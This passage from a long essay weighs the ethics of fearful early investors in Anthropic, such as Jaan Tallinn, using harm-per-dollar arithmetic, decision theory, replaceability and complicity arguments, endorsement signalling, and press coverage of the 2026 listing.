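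Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round as Tallinn. He now says that he and his wife invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Critics report that he came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Some employees have since said that this was a priority at the time but never a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier.

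In 2021, Tallinn had no reason to expect a 260-fold return, and if he heard the same assurances, he had reason to expect a low *h*. Those assurances would not give an investor today the same reason.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include Nobel laureates and many safety researchers. But Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Those signatories presumably don't object to Anthropic's speed. A co-founder of the rival developer xAI also signed. The statement is good evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's existence raises the risk of catastrophe.

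The same caution applies to a claim by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true just because Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic vanished, another company would become the most likely one, and the total risk might be higher or lower. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

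Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a stronger claim.

*Anthropic delenda est* argues that Anthropic does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence, and does further harm by persuading people that someone can already build it safely. If this is right, a dollar invested in Anthropic does more harm than a dollar invested in a careless rival, and displacing careless investors' money from Anthropic has no value.

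Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is less sure that building AI more safely than the competition is moral. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does this also has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. In his view, Anthropic's precautions matter less than whether it uses its position to stop the race.

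### How large could the harm per dollar be?

One argument for a small *h* is that AI companies have far more money than safety groups. Suppose they spend 50 times as much, and that 1% more company spending does as much harm as 1% more safety spending does good. An average company dollar then does a fiftieth as much harm as a safety dollar does good, so the safety spending easily outweighs the harm of investing, even with 100% additionality.

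But the money in Anthropic's first round was unusual because it helped some of the world's most experienced language-model researchers start a new competitor. If each of those dollars did 100 times the average harm, the ratio would be 2. The safety spending would still outweigh the harm at 10% additionality, where the limit is 12.5, but not at 100%, where the limit is 1.25.

The timing of an investment could reduce its harm. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has defended the idea of a hardware overhang. On this view, if developers had moved more slowly in the early years, computer chips would have kept improving, and AI might later have advanced in a sudden and more dangerous jump. Remmelt Ellen replies that demand from AI companies is what makes chip makers expand production. The huge chip orders of 2026 are evidence for his view, though chips would have improved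 somewhat without AI.

In 2025, Tallinn said that a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him, but that a difference might still emerge.

### Does safety spending do good?

Safety spending could also do more harm than good. One participant in an online discussion about AI shares estimated that all the money spent on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, had made the situation slightly worse. They thought researchers had published ideas useful to AI developers without getting much closer to a solution.

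The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others published an influential paper on the method in 2017. Ellen argues that the method made OpenAI's GPT models pleasant enough to sell, and so helped start the race that safety researchers feared.

Christiano has defended the work as having little downside. Ellen himself gives a partial defence when he says that customers and regulators would have pushed any leading company to train its models in a similar way. If so, the 2017 research did less harm than he suggests, but it also deserves less credit for making models better behaved. This suggests that *s* for this kind of research is more likely near zero than negative.

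The participant who criticised alignment research later said that they did not object to groups that warn the public or lobby governments. Someone who shares that view should want Tallinn to change what he funds, and might even be glad that he has more to spend. Research on how to test models for dangerous abilities may also be safer to fund than research that makes them more useful.

Donations meant for safety can also end up funding a frontier company. Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI in its early years, when a donor could reasonably have counted that as safety spending. He later fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, and it is now one of the leading frontier companies.

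Ellen asked Tallinn whether the safety efforts he had funded had made up for the companies' progress and the extra competition. Tallinn agreed that this was a real question and wrote that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning uncertainty about whether an action does good or harm on balance. He said it keeps coming up in grant debates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also said he could not remember a case outside AI of people worrying that a start-up would do net harm, and he thinks this rarity is the main reason venture capitalists tend to dismiss the danger.

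Uncertainty about whether safety work helps or harms reduces its expected benefit without necessarily eliminating it. If a safety dollar has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, it does 0.2 units of good on average. In the example with a multiple of 5 and 10% additionality, the harm per company dollar would then have to stay below 2.5 units instead of 12.5. If the average were negative, a higher return would make things worse because it would pay for more harmful work. Donors can partly protect themselves by ending funding for work they see going badly, but an investor cannot take back money that a company has already spent.

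### What does the test leave out?

The test assumes that good can cancel harm. This makes some sense when both are changes in the probability of the same catastrophe, but less when the harm comes first. Tallinn's investment reached Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, but most of the gains cannot reach safety groups before 2027, and later grants could not repair a catastrophe that happened in between.

Some people also reject the trade on principle. Elmore objects to anyone building superintelligence without the public's consent. On that view, an investor who helps expose others to a serious risk wrongs them even if his donations reduce their total risk, much as a dangerous driver cannot excuse himself by donating to road safety.

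Another weakness is that the return and the harm depend on the same events. If Anthropic had failed, the shares would have paid nothing and the money would probably have done little harm. The 260-fold return occurs in futures where the early money helped create a leading frontier company. Consider an investor who, in 2021, saw a 2% chance of that outcome and expected no harm otherwise. Under the test, each extra dollar could do up to 675 times as much harm in the successful future as a safety dollar does good. That limit is about half the one calculated with hindsight. At a 1% chance, the limit is 50 times.

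The investor's mistakes are also likely to favor investing. Someone who admires Anthropic's founders will tend to expect a high return and little harm, and someone who wants to invest will find it easy to believe that others would have supplied the money. Suppose an investor believes that the multiple is 5, additionality is 10%, and a dollar for the company does as much harm as a dollar of safety spending does good. The investment then seems to pass by a factor of 12.5. But suppose the multiple is really 3.5, additionality is 30% and the harm is four times as large, none of which would be surprising for a bet on a new company in 2021. The break-even ratio is then about 1.7, and the investment fails by a factor of more than two.

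## Is "someone else would have invested" a good excuse?

Tallinn thinks most critics of his investing wrongly assume that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. But he accepts a version of the criticism that does not depend on how much difference he made. In 2025 he called it fair "from the FDT perspective".

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a reasoning procedure that may be used in several places. Someone who follows FDT asks what would happen if the procedure gave a certain answer everywhere it is used, instead of asking only what their own act would cause. For example, if two identical computer programs must each choose whether to cooperate, they will make the same choice, so under FDT both should cooperate.

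Tallinn explained that he uses the name more loosely, for thinking about policies instead of individual acts and about how a policy would apply to everyone in his "reference class", the people whose position resembles his. He thought Wei Dai plausibly belonged to it. Both men had money, feared AI, and had the chance to invest when Anthropic started. Tallinn invested and Wei Dai declined, so the comparison is between a world where everyone like them follows Tallinn's policy and one where everyone follows Wei Dai's.

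### Does one investor's choice affect what the others choose?

Wei Dai replied that he did not endorse using FDT here, even though he had proposed an earlier related theory, updateless decision theory. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and that he mostly relies on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His refusal had rested mainly on concerns such as endorsement, not on decision theory.

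His best guess was that people's decisions have very little "logical correlation". He suspected that if somebody worked out the mathematics of FDT for humans, the reference class for a typical decision would be tiny, basically copies of the same person in other possible universes. People differ in how much risk they accept, how they feel about giving money away, which ethical limits they recognise and how far they trust others' intentions. He and Tallinn, for example, shared the same fear and still made opposite choices.

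Another participant thought this was too strict and suggested that a softer version of the theory, with partial correlations, should support people's intuition about it. That may be right, but nobody in the discussion said how to measure a partial correlation between two investors.

Another objection is that a person's decision is linked only to the decisions of people who reason as he does. If someone refuses to invest only because of FDT, similar people who have never adopted the theory will still invest. Very few venture capitalists reason using FDT, though a few of the donors worried about AI in 2021 might have.

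People can also influence each other by talking, making promises and caring about their reputations, which requires no unusual decision theory. Wei Dai says Anthropic invited a number of people from the same circles to invest, so the group was probably small enough to discuss the decision together. Remmelt Ellen's proposal that the safety community should have coordinated against the company relies on this ordinary kind of influence.

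### What can ten investors do that one cannot?

Suppose ten investors who fear AI each get an offer to fund a new company, which needs money from any five of them to start. Once started, it will do 20 units of harm. Each investor in it will later donate their gains, which will do 1 unit more good than donating the gains from an ordinary investment would have done. If fewer than five invest, the company returns their money.

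| Investors who refuse | Does the company start? | Harm | Good from donations | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | Yes | 20 | 9 | −11 |
| 5 | Yes | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| 6 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each investor believes the other nine will take part. If they do, each is right that refusing alone would not stop the company and would make things slightly worse by removing a donor. Every refusal up to the fifth has the same effect, but the sixth stops the company and improves the result by 15 units. Ten people can therefore each reason correctly and still produce a result they all wanted to avoid.

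Thinking about the whole group can also favour investing. If the company did only 8 units of harm, the ten investors would together do 2 units of net good by all investing, which is better than all staying out. So Tallinn can accept the criticism as fair and still defend his policy, but he has to base his defence on the group's combined effect instead of his own.

A pact to refuse is fairly stable among people who share the same aims and estimates. If exactly six refuse, any one of them could start the company by investing, but none has a reason to, because the result would be −15. If all ten refuse, it would take five defectors to start the company, so a larger pact can survive a few members who secretly care more about profit or who decide that the company is harmless.

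Getting people to join is harder, because the first five refusals only lose donations. The investors could solve this with conditional promises, each agreeing to refuse if at least five others do. Without such promises, a group that is too small can make the outcome worse. If five of the ten follow FDT and refuse while the other five invest, the result is −15. If the first five had never heard of the theory and had invested too, it would have been −10.

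Outside investors who do not share the fear can make the pact fail. One outsider willing to put in an equal amount raises the number of refusals needed to stop the company from six to seven. With four outsiders, all ten members must refuse, so a single defection starts the company. With five outsiders, or a single fund rich enough to replace five investors, the company starts no matter what the ten do, and each member who refuses loses 1 unit without preventing anything.

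Tallinn's and Midha's accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had enough outsiders willing to invest in 2021. The threshold is also less sharp in practice than in the example, because a start-up that falls short of its funding target can begin with less money. A pact with too few members might therefore still have made Anthropic smaller or slower.

### Is a small chance of making the difference enough to matter?

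Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defends judging acts by their own results, even when a single act seems to change nothing. In its main example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate only when he has sold the last one. Most purchases affect no chickens, but one in every 25 causes the farm to raise and slaughter 25 more. A shopper who does not know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, an average of one chicken per purchase.

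"The butcher won't notice" is therefore probably true, but it is still a bad excuse. More generally, if *n* people act and one unknown person among them triggers a harm of size *B*, the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*. With ten investors and 20 units of harm, each investment would do 2 units of expected harm, twice the good that one investor's donations do.

But the investors' position differs from the shopper's. If ten people invest and the company needs five, nobody's money is decisive. An individual investor needs to estimate the chance that exactly four of the other nine will invest. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of investing, that chance is about 0.08%, so investing has an expected loss of about 0.01 units and an expected gain of nearly 1 unit. If each has a 70% chance, the chance that exactly four invest is about 7%. The expected loss is then 1.1 units and the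 expected gain is 0.9, so it is better to refuse.

A moderate change in how confident an investor is about the others can thus reverse the answer. The calculation probably also understates the risk for the confident investor, because people in a small community talk. If one becomes worried, others may too, which makes a result close to the threshold more likely.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Kagan, Peter Singer and others are wrong to think expected consequences solve this kind of problem. The example of the ten investors shows one way their solution can fail. When there is a lot of slack, the chance of being decisive can be far below the average that Kagan's formula assumes.

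Kagan allows for such cases by imagining a light at the butcher's counter that flashes yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order and otherwise stays green. A shopper who sees green can buy a chicken knowing that it makes no difference. Somebody who bought Anthropic shares in the listing was close to that position, because demand seems to have far exceeded supply. An investor in 2021 was not, or at least could not have been sure of it.

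Kagan would not accept Tallinn's concession as it stands. He sets aside the question "what if everyone did that?" because by that test an act can be wrong even if it has no bad results. He is also skeptical of group duties, since it is unclear how they pass to each member, or what a member should do when a group duty conflicts with one of their own duties.

He also rejects dividing the result among the participants. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person would seem justified in joining them instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. Dividing Anthropic's harm equally among its investors has the same fault, because an investor's share may not match what would have changed if they had stayed out.

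### Does it help that the replacement would have been worse?

MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, used replaceability to defend working in controversial industries in order to donate. His paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) begins with Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had not taken the job, a slightly less capable doctor would have saved nine, so her taking it saves only one more life a week.

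The same reasoning can excuse harm. If Sophie instead takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company, she replaces an engineer who would have caused at least as much pollution and donated much less. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that even the people the company harms would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

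Tallinn's case resembles Sophie's because carbon dioxide affects everyone, and so would an AI catastrophe. If his donations reduce the risk by more than his investment increases it, the people he put at risk end up safer. MacAskill finds it harder to defend a trader whose wheat speculation hurts some poor people while her donations help others. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, he thinks her donations must do significantly more good than her trading does harm.

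Two differences make the comparison less favourable to Tallinn. An employer usually has a fixed number of vacancies, so taking a job keeps someone else out. A company, however, can often enlarge a funding round to fit another investor. A conscientious engineer may also be able to reduce pollution at work, whereas a conscientious investor's money buys as many computer chips as anyone else's.

Oskar Schindler, MacAskill's real-life example, shows why the second difference matters. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews, but he also deliberately ran the factories badly, so a replacement would have supplied the German army better. An investor can do something similar only by influencing the company, which most small shareholders cannot do.

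MacAskill's argument also depends on knowing what the replacement would have done. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) puts less emphasis on replaceability than the careers charity had before. It advises that you need a much more detailed analysis, like the charity's work on doctors, to be confident that you would have little impact because you are replaceable. It also suggests asking a potential employer what they would do if they could not hire you. An investor could similarly ask founders what they would do without the investment, although founders who want the money have reasons to slant their answer.

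The philosopher Bernard Williams offered a counterexample in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job making them. If he declines, someone else will take the job and do it with much more zeal. As MacAskill retells it, Williams thinks George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. George's replacement corresponds closely to the "money that doesn't care" that Tallinn wanted to displace.

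Williams thought that consequences can outweigh a person's integrity. In another of his cases, Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died anyway, and Williams thought Jim would probably be right to do it. He objected that utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing, make the choice look too easy.

MacAskill answers the George case with the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed great integrity. He thinks someone who opposes an industry because of its effects is mistaken to refuse a job in it that would reduce those effects, since their real commitment is to the people affected, who would be better off if they took the job.

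This is a good defence if the investor is right about the effects. Engels could be confident that capitalism's survival did not depend on his job. Tallinn has much less reason for confidence, since he admits he may not know whether some of his choices do good or harm. If he is wrong about the effects, he will have acted against his deepest commitment while believing he served it.

### Can taking part be wrong even if it changes nothing?

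Under the complicity principle proposed by Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, regardless of "the actual difference" they make. A blog post, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, illustrates this with the crews that bombed Dresden in 1945. One crew's absence might not have changed the number of deaths, but the post argues that there would still be something morally wrong with a crew member who did not care what had happened because his own bombs made no difference.

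Kutz bases this on what he calls participatory intentions, meaning each person's intention to do their part in something the group is doing together. Tallinn's role at Anthropic fits this better than most shareholders' roles do. He sought out the founders and led the first round, whereas someone who owns a little of the company through a pension fund may not even know it.

Kutz applies his theory of joint action to shareholders. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, replies that Kutz misapplies it, because shareholders intentionally take part in the stock market, not in the companies they own. This is convincing for people who trade listed shares, including those who bought Anthropic on the exchange in November 2026. It is less convincing for the Series A, when there was no market in the shares and a few investors had chosen to help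 start a particular company.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* proposes, as an alternative to Kutz's account, that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on an organisation's norms. This would apply more naturally to Anthropic's staff than to an outside investor.

Other philosophers object that taking part in a harm makes someone guilty only if they help to cause it. But an investor can help to cause something without being necessary for it. If five people push a car over a cliff when four would have been enough, all five still helped to push it over. Likewise, Tallinn's money paid for some of Anthropic's early work, even if another investor would otherwise have paid for it. People still disagree about whether that work was wrong. The Dresden crews took part in actual killing, whereas Anthropic's defenders say its work makes a catastrophe less likely.

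Irvine (1987), in *The ethics of investing*, also proposes a test that does not depend on one investor's effect. He says investors should ask whether the sort of investment they are considering, "if made by many people", would enable others to do wrong. If it would, they act wrongly by making it. He thinks the wrong lies in enabling wrongdoing rather than in profiting from it, and he rejects the view that investing in an evil company is always wrong.

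This is close to Tallinn's own policy-level reasoning, and a weakness of both is that the answer depends on how the investor describes the investment. If many people bought shares in new AI companies, that would plainly enable those companies to grow. If they also gave all the gains to safety work, the companies would still grow, but the safety field would become much richer too. Under Irvine's test, which concerns only the enabling, both are wrong if the companies do wrong. An investor who cares about the total effect would treat the two cases very differently.

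Larmer (1997), in *The Ethics of Investing*, replies that Irvine rejects the rule against investing in evil companies too early, and that Irvine's own principle presupposes it. An investor has to decide which companies do wrong before asking whether buying their shares enables wrongdoing. In Anthropic's case, most of the argument is about whether the company is doing wrong.

*The Ethics of Shareholding* sets a stricter condition, concluding that buying shares in a company that is behaving badly is wrong unless the buyer is able and willing to stop the bad behaviour. Holders of non-voting shares would usually fail to meet it, as would almost anyone who bought at the listing. Under this rule, someone who invests only to earn money for donations cannot justify owning shares in a badly behaved company, however much they give.

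### Does giving the profits away answer the objection?

Sandberg's thesis *The Ethics of Investing. Making Money or Making a Difference?* (2008) gives the invest-and-donate strategy its clearest philosophical support. Sandberg argues that individuals achieve little by avoiding bad companies, because they control so little of the market, and little by trying to reform those companies as shareholders. The thesis defends more radical options, including making as much money as possible from investments and donating it to good causes.

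Donating answers the complaint that an investor gets rich from wrongdoing, but it does not answer Irvine or Kutz. Irvine rejects that complaint and objects instead to enabling the wrongdoing, which the investor does by paying for the shares. On the blog post's account of Kutz, people who took part in a collective wrong owe something afterwards, such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active help in repairing the damage. Tallinn's donations could be part of what he owes, but they would not show that he was right to invest.

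Someone who judges a policy by its results counts the donations, but also everything else its followers do. The earlier example of a fivefold return assumed 10% additionality, which is reasonable for one replaceable investor but not for a whole group. At 100% additionality, the limit on the harm per company dollar falls from 12.5 times the good done by a safety dollar to 1.25 times.

The group's giving may also be less reliable than its best-known member's. MacAskill worries that people who set out to earn and donate will adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money, and suggests they could bind themselves with a legal deed. Even sincere donors can lose their shares to creditors. If only 30% of the group's shares reach donors, roughly the proportion for Tallinn and FTX combined, the limit falls again, to about 0.4. Anyone choosing a rule for a whole group of investors should expect some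 of them never to give, even though nobody could have known in 2021 that FTX would collapse.

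## Does investing in a company endorse it?

An investor can buy shares in a company they distrust, but other people see only the purchase, not the reason for it. Remmelt Ellen told Tallinn in 2025 that people could reasonably interpret an investment in an AI company as endorsing its existence. Tallinn agreed and said the concern had made him hesitate too. He said that around that time he had a call about it with "nate & eliezer", presumably Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder, but he did not say what they advised.

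Endorsing an AI company can mean believing that AI development is safe enough to continue, that the world is better off with the company in it, or just that the company is more careful than its rivals. Tallinn has never claimed that AI development is safe enough, and he was torn about whether the world needed another frontier company. But in 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was the most safety-conscious of the leading AI companies. So people could correctly conclude from his investment that he preferred Anthropic to its rivals, but not that he thought it was safe.

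### How much can people infer from an investment?

In signalling theory, a branch of economics, an act is informative when people with one view do it more often than people with another. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an investor trusts Anthropic to handle AI safely, and then learns that the investor has bought shares. With some invented numbers:

| Investor | Chance of investing if they trust the company | Chance of investing if they do not | Observer's new estimate that they trust it |
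|---|---|---|---|
| Venture firm | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Known critic of AI | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Known critic who openly invests in order to donate | 30% | 15% | 67% |

How strongly a purchase suggests trust depends on how much more likely the investor is to buy shares in a company they trust than in one they distrust. A venture firm mostly cares whether the shares will go up, so its views on safety hardly affect what it buys, and the purchase is almost no evidence of those views. A critic of AI would rarely buy shares in a company they distrusted, so the same purchase by a critic is strong evidence of trust.

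Venture firms' behaviour fits the first row. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reports that at least 95 investors have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PitchBook. That is about a third of Anthropic's roughly 300 investors and two fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230. An investor in both companies can't be endorsing Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's.

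In the past, venture firms normally backed only one company in a new field and treated investing in its direct competitor as a conflict of interest. When Sound Ventures, which already owned part of OpenAI, wanted to invest in Anthropic around 2023, it asked both chief executives for permission, according to a person familiar with the matter. By February 2026, Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was about to invest more than $200 million in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). The Information reports that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to back Anthropic and several other rivals, but the request was not binding.

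Tallinn's case falls between the second and third rows. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, which suggests he does not invest only in companies he admires. He also now says openly that he invests in AI to pay for safety work. But he did not give this reason in his early interviews, and he was selective among AI companies. Semafor reports that he met regularly with Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to fund its safety research, but never invested in the company. People who knew this had more reason to see his investment in Anthropic as an endorsement.

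They also had reason to think Tallinn was well informed, and an investor's trust is useful evidence about a company only if the investor knows something about it. By 2021 he had known Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for about ten years. According to ERR, he spoke by phone in 2011 with Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and told them his own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe was at least 10 per cent. Few venture capitalists could have claimed to know Amodei so well, or to have asked him about this danger for so long.

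### Why did Wei Dai decline to invest?

Wei Dai said in 2025 that he had turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round because he did not want to contribute to the risk of human extinction. In particular, he did not want to suggest that starting another AI company was a good idea for safety, or that Anthropic's key people were likely to be careful enough. He was commenting in an online discussion of a proposal to open the ownership of advanced AI companies to a much wider public.

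When Tallinn brought up the refusal soon afterwards, Wei Dai restated his main reasons, which were that he did not want to signal approval or get personally involved in something he thought raised the risk. He also considered it important to avoid a conflict of interest that could have biased what he thought and said about Anthropic.

He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from Amodei's private document "The Big Blob of Compute". He thought discussing the document in public would be bad manners, so he said nothing about his refusal until 2023, when Amodei's views were widely known.

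Wei Dai suspected that Anthropic had invited him and other people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities to invest because it wanted their implicit endorsement. He had also considered that the company might want safety-minded people to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, they would have invested through a pooled vehicle, and its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have voted on their behalf. Anthropic told him that this arrangement was common among start-ups. He accepted that, but noted that some vehicles let their members decide how to vote.

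A simpler explanation is that Anthropic needed the money. If Midha is right that 21 of 22 venture firms said no, the founders had good reason to ask rich people they already knew. The voting arrangement is also weaker evidence about Tallinn, because he could apparently have had a board seat. Still, Anthropic could have wanted the investors' reputations as well as their money, and Amodei did publicly praise the first investors for supporting its mission.

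Wei Dai didn't publicize his refusal to invest, so it had almost no effect on what others believed in 2021. Companies announce their investors but not the people who declined. Even a public refusal would have been weak evidence, because most critics of AI would not invest in any given start-up, whatever they thought of it. With the numbers in the table, learning that a known critic had declined would lower the observer's estimate from 50% to about 42%, whereas learning that the critic had invested would raise it to 91%. Anthropic could therefore gain much more from a critic's investment than it could lose from a refusal.

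Someone who refused to invest in 2021 without explaining why may also have expected to lose money, as most venture firms apparently did. One participant in the 2025 discussion asked Wei Dai for an older comment proving that safety had been his real reason. He could offer only the one from 2023, by which time Anthropic's valuation had already risen several times over.

### Who notices, and what might they do?

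The reactions of engineers and researchers choosing an employer probably matter most. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analysed an experiment on AngelList Talent, a website for start-up jobs. Between February and April 2020, the site showed randomly chosen users a badge on jobs at companies with a top-tier investor. The badge named a famous company that the investor had also backed, for example "Same Investor as Amazon". Other users saw the same jobs without the badge.

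Users who saw the investor badge were 67% more likely to apply. A separate badge for companies that had recently raised money had no significant effect, so job seekers cared about who had invested, not how recently. The investor badge had a stronger effect for companies that had not yet reached their Series B. Anthropic was at that stage when Tallinn led its first round. The effect did not vary with candidate quality.

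This is good evidence that an investor's name can help a young company independently of the money. But NBER's *Track Record of Startups’ Investors Draws Potential Workers* reports that 23 firms were behind the badges. These firms were famous for picking successful companies, and job seekers may simply have wanted to join one. The experiment also counted applications rather than hires.

A well-known venture firm would probably have appealed to most engineers more than Tallinn. His name would have meant more to people who were afraid of AI and needed reassurance before helping to build it. Replacing him with a venture firm might therefore have brought Anthropic just as many applicants, but fewer who cared about safety.

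A participant in the discussion with Wei Dai claimed that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because safety people seemed to endorse the company, and that this endorsement accounts for a very large part of the company's value. This claim goes well beyond the evidence. Investors were only one source of the endorsement, since 80,000 Hours was also recommending jobs at Anthropic and the founders had their own reputation. One employee who joined in 2021 wrote that they had seen Anthropic as an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. They did not mention the investors, although people often do not know everything that reassured them.

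Even a few hires could be worth more to a company than the extra money an investor supplies. Suppose ten researchers joined Anthropic because Tallinn and other safety-minded investors had backed it, and would otherwise have stayed out of AI companies. Suppose also that Anthropic would have had to pay $1 million a year each for three years to attract equally good people. The endorsement was then worth $30 million to the company. If Tallinn was responsible for all of it, that is half of the $60 million Forbes estimates he invested, and five times the $6 million of extra money he supplied at 10% additionality.

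In the earlier test, the harm from endorsement, *e*, would be half of *h*, the harm done by an extra dollar for the company. With a multiple of 5 and 10% additionality, the safety spending would outweigh the harm only if an extra company dollar did less than about 2.1 times as much harm as a safety dollar does good. Without the endorsement, the limit was 12.5 times. These inputs are guesses. Recruits who came because they cared about safety might also have made Anthropic more careful, which would turn part of the harm from endorsement into a benefit.

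Other investors probably paid less attention. Another participant told Wei Dai that the vast majority of potential investors would not have considered his decision. That is surely true of the funds that own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less certain for the small group of donors worried about AI in 2021, who talked to each other and took advice from the same people. Ellen writes that Karnofsky advised Dustin Moskovitz to invest, which suggests that advisers could matter at least as much as other investors' example.

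The effect on policymakers and the public is harder to judge. They might think that Tallinn cannot really be so afraid if he owns part of Anthropic, or they might take his warnings more seriously because he has seen the industry from inside and would lose money if governments restricted it. According to ERR News, he spent a week in September 2026 at the UN General Assembly in New York, as part of a year of travelling to tell policymakers, investors and others that AI could end humanity. There seems to be no survey showing whether his audiences know about his shares, or whether knowing changes their minds.

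### What did the press make of his gains?

Newspapers covered Tallinn heavily around the November 2026 listing, usually contrasting his fears about AI with his fortune. NDTV Profit called him an "AI doomer" who stood to make billions, and Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* drew the same contrast in its headline. CzechCrunch wrote that he had warned for years that AI would destroy humanity, that he had now made a fortune from it, and that he admits the paradox.

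Some coverage exaggerated the contrast. Several articles repeated Tallinn's 2020 statement to CNBC that humanity has a one in six chance of not surviving the century. According to Mint, he took that figure from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, whose book covers threats to humanity in general, so it was not an estimate of the danger from AI alone. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* credits him in its headline with foreseeing Anthropic's power, which is hard to reconcile with CNBC's report that he did not expect the company to be profitable. The Rzeczpospolita article also says he invested $124 million, but that was the size of the whole round. Tallinn declined to comment on how much he stood to make.

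The journalists did not treat his Anthropic shares as a simple endorsement. They saw a paradox in the investment because they believed he was still afraid.

Hypocrisy is a more serious charge, which means claiming to believe something you don't or breaking a rule you apply to other people. Tallinn was giving Amodei alarming estimates ten years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent his fears to make the investment look principled. He also doesn't tell other worried people never to invest. In 2023 he publicly supported a six-month pause in AI research that would have applied to Anthropic, and said he was disappointed that the company had not signed the letter calling for it.

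The charge could still prove justified, because he has not yet been free to sell. If he sells in 2027 and keeps most of the money, critics will have a much stronger case. ERR News mentioned his plan to put the returns into safety non-profits. NDTV Profit mentioned the research centres he had helped to found but not this plan, so its readers could not tell that the profit was meant to fund safety work.

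Wei Dai's complaint is different and would stand even if Tallinn were completely sincere. He thinks founders and early investors in these companies have made humanity less safe, and he finds it hard to accept a plan that would legitimise their enormous returns. He is partly concerned about incentives, because people deciding whether to start or fund the next AI company can see how well Anthropic's backers have done. Someone defending the proposal replied that the early investors had followed the existing rules, and that governments could tax very large gains more heavily without confiscating them. Tallinn could answer the fairness complaint by giving away nearly everything, but future founders and investors would still know how much money there was to make.

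### Would it help to publish one's concerns first?

Ellen proposed that investors who expect a start-up to do more harm than good should say so publicly before they invest. Engineers thinking of applying could then make up their own minds and know what to watch for, and the statement might help people hold the executives to account. Tallinn's reply did not take up the proposal.

A statement made in advance would correct the mistaken inference directly and be more believable than a later explanation. By the time Moskovitz said he had invested to promote safety rather than racing, he was already among the investors who had gained most from Anthropic. Wei Dai had trouble proving his motives even though he had made no money from the company. A dated document would have given both men evidence that didn't depend on their memory.

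Such a list from Tallinn in 2021 might have included the risks that another competitor would speed up the race, that Anthropic would later need investors who cared mainly about profit, and that it would eventually push the frontier. A researcher with a job offer from Anthropic would have learned more from that list than from Tallinn's name in the funding announcement.

The proposal has costs, though:

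- Founders can choose their investors, and may prefer one who keeps quiet. If they turn the critic away, the critic loses the gains, the access and the chance to keep careless money out.
- Some concerns rest on private information. Wei Dai's came from a document he did not feel free to discuss, and investors often see confidential plans before they decide.
- A detailed list could make the endorsement stronger. Readers might conclude that a careful critic had studied every danger and still thought the company worth funding.

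The participant who replied to Wei Dai suggested a simpler version, in which the investor states publicly that the investment is not an endorsement. Another participant doubted that an investor could do this and still be welcome in later rounds. If that is right, the disclaimer would mainly hurt people who want to keep investing. Someone who plans to buy once and hold has less to lose, and a buyer of listed shares doesn't need anyone's permission to invest.

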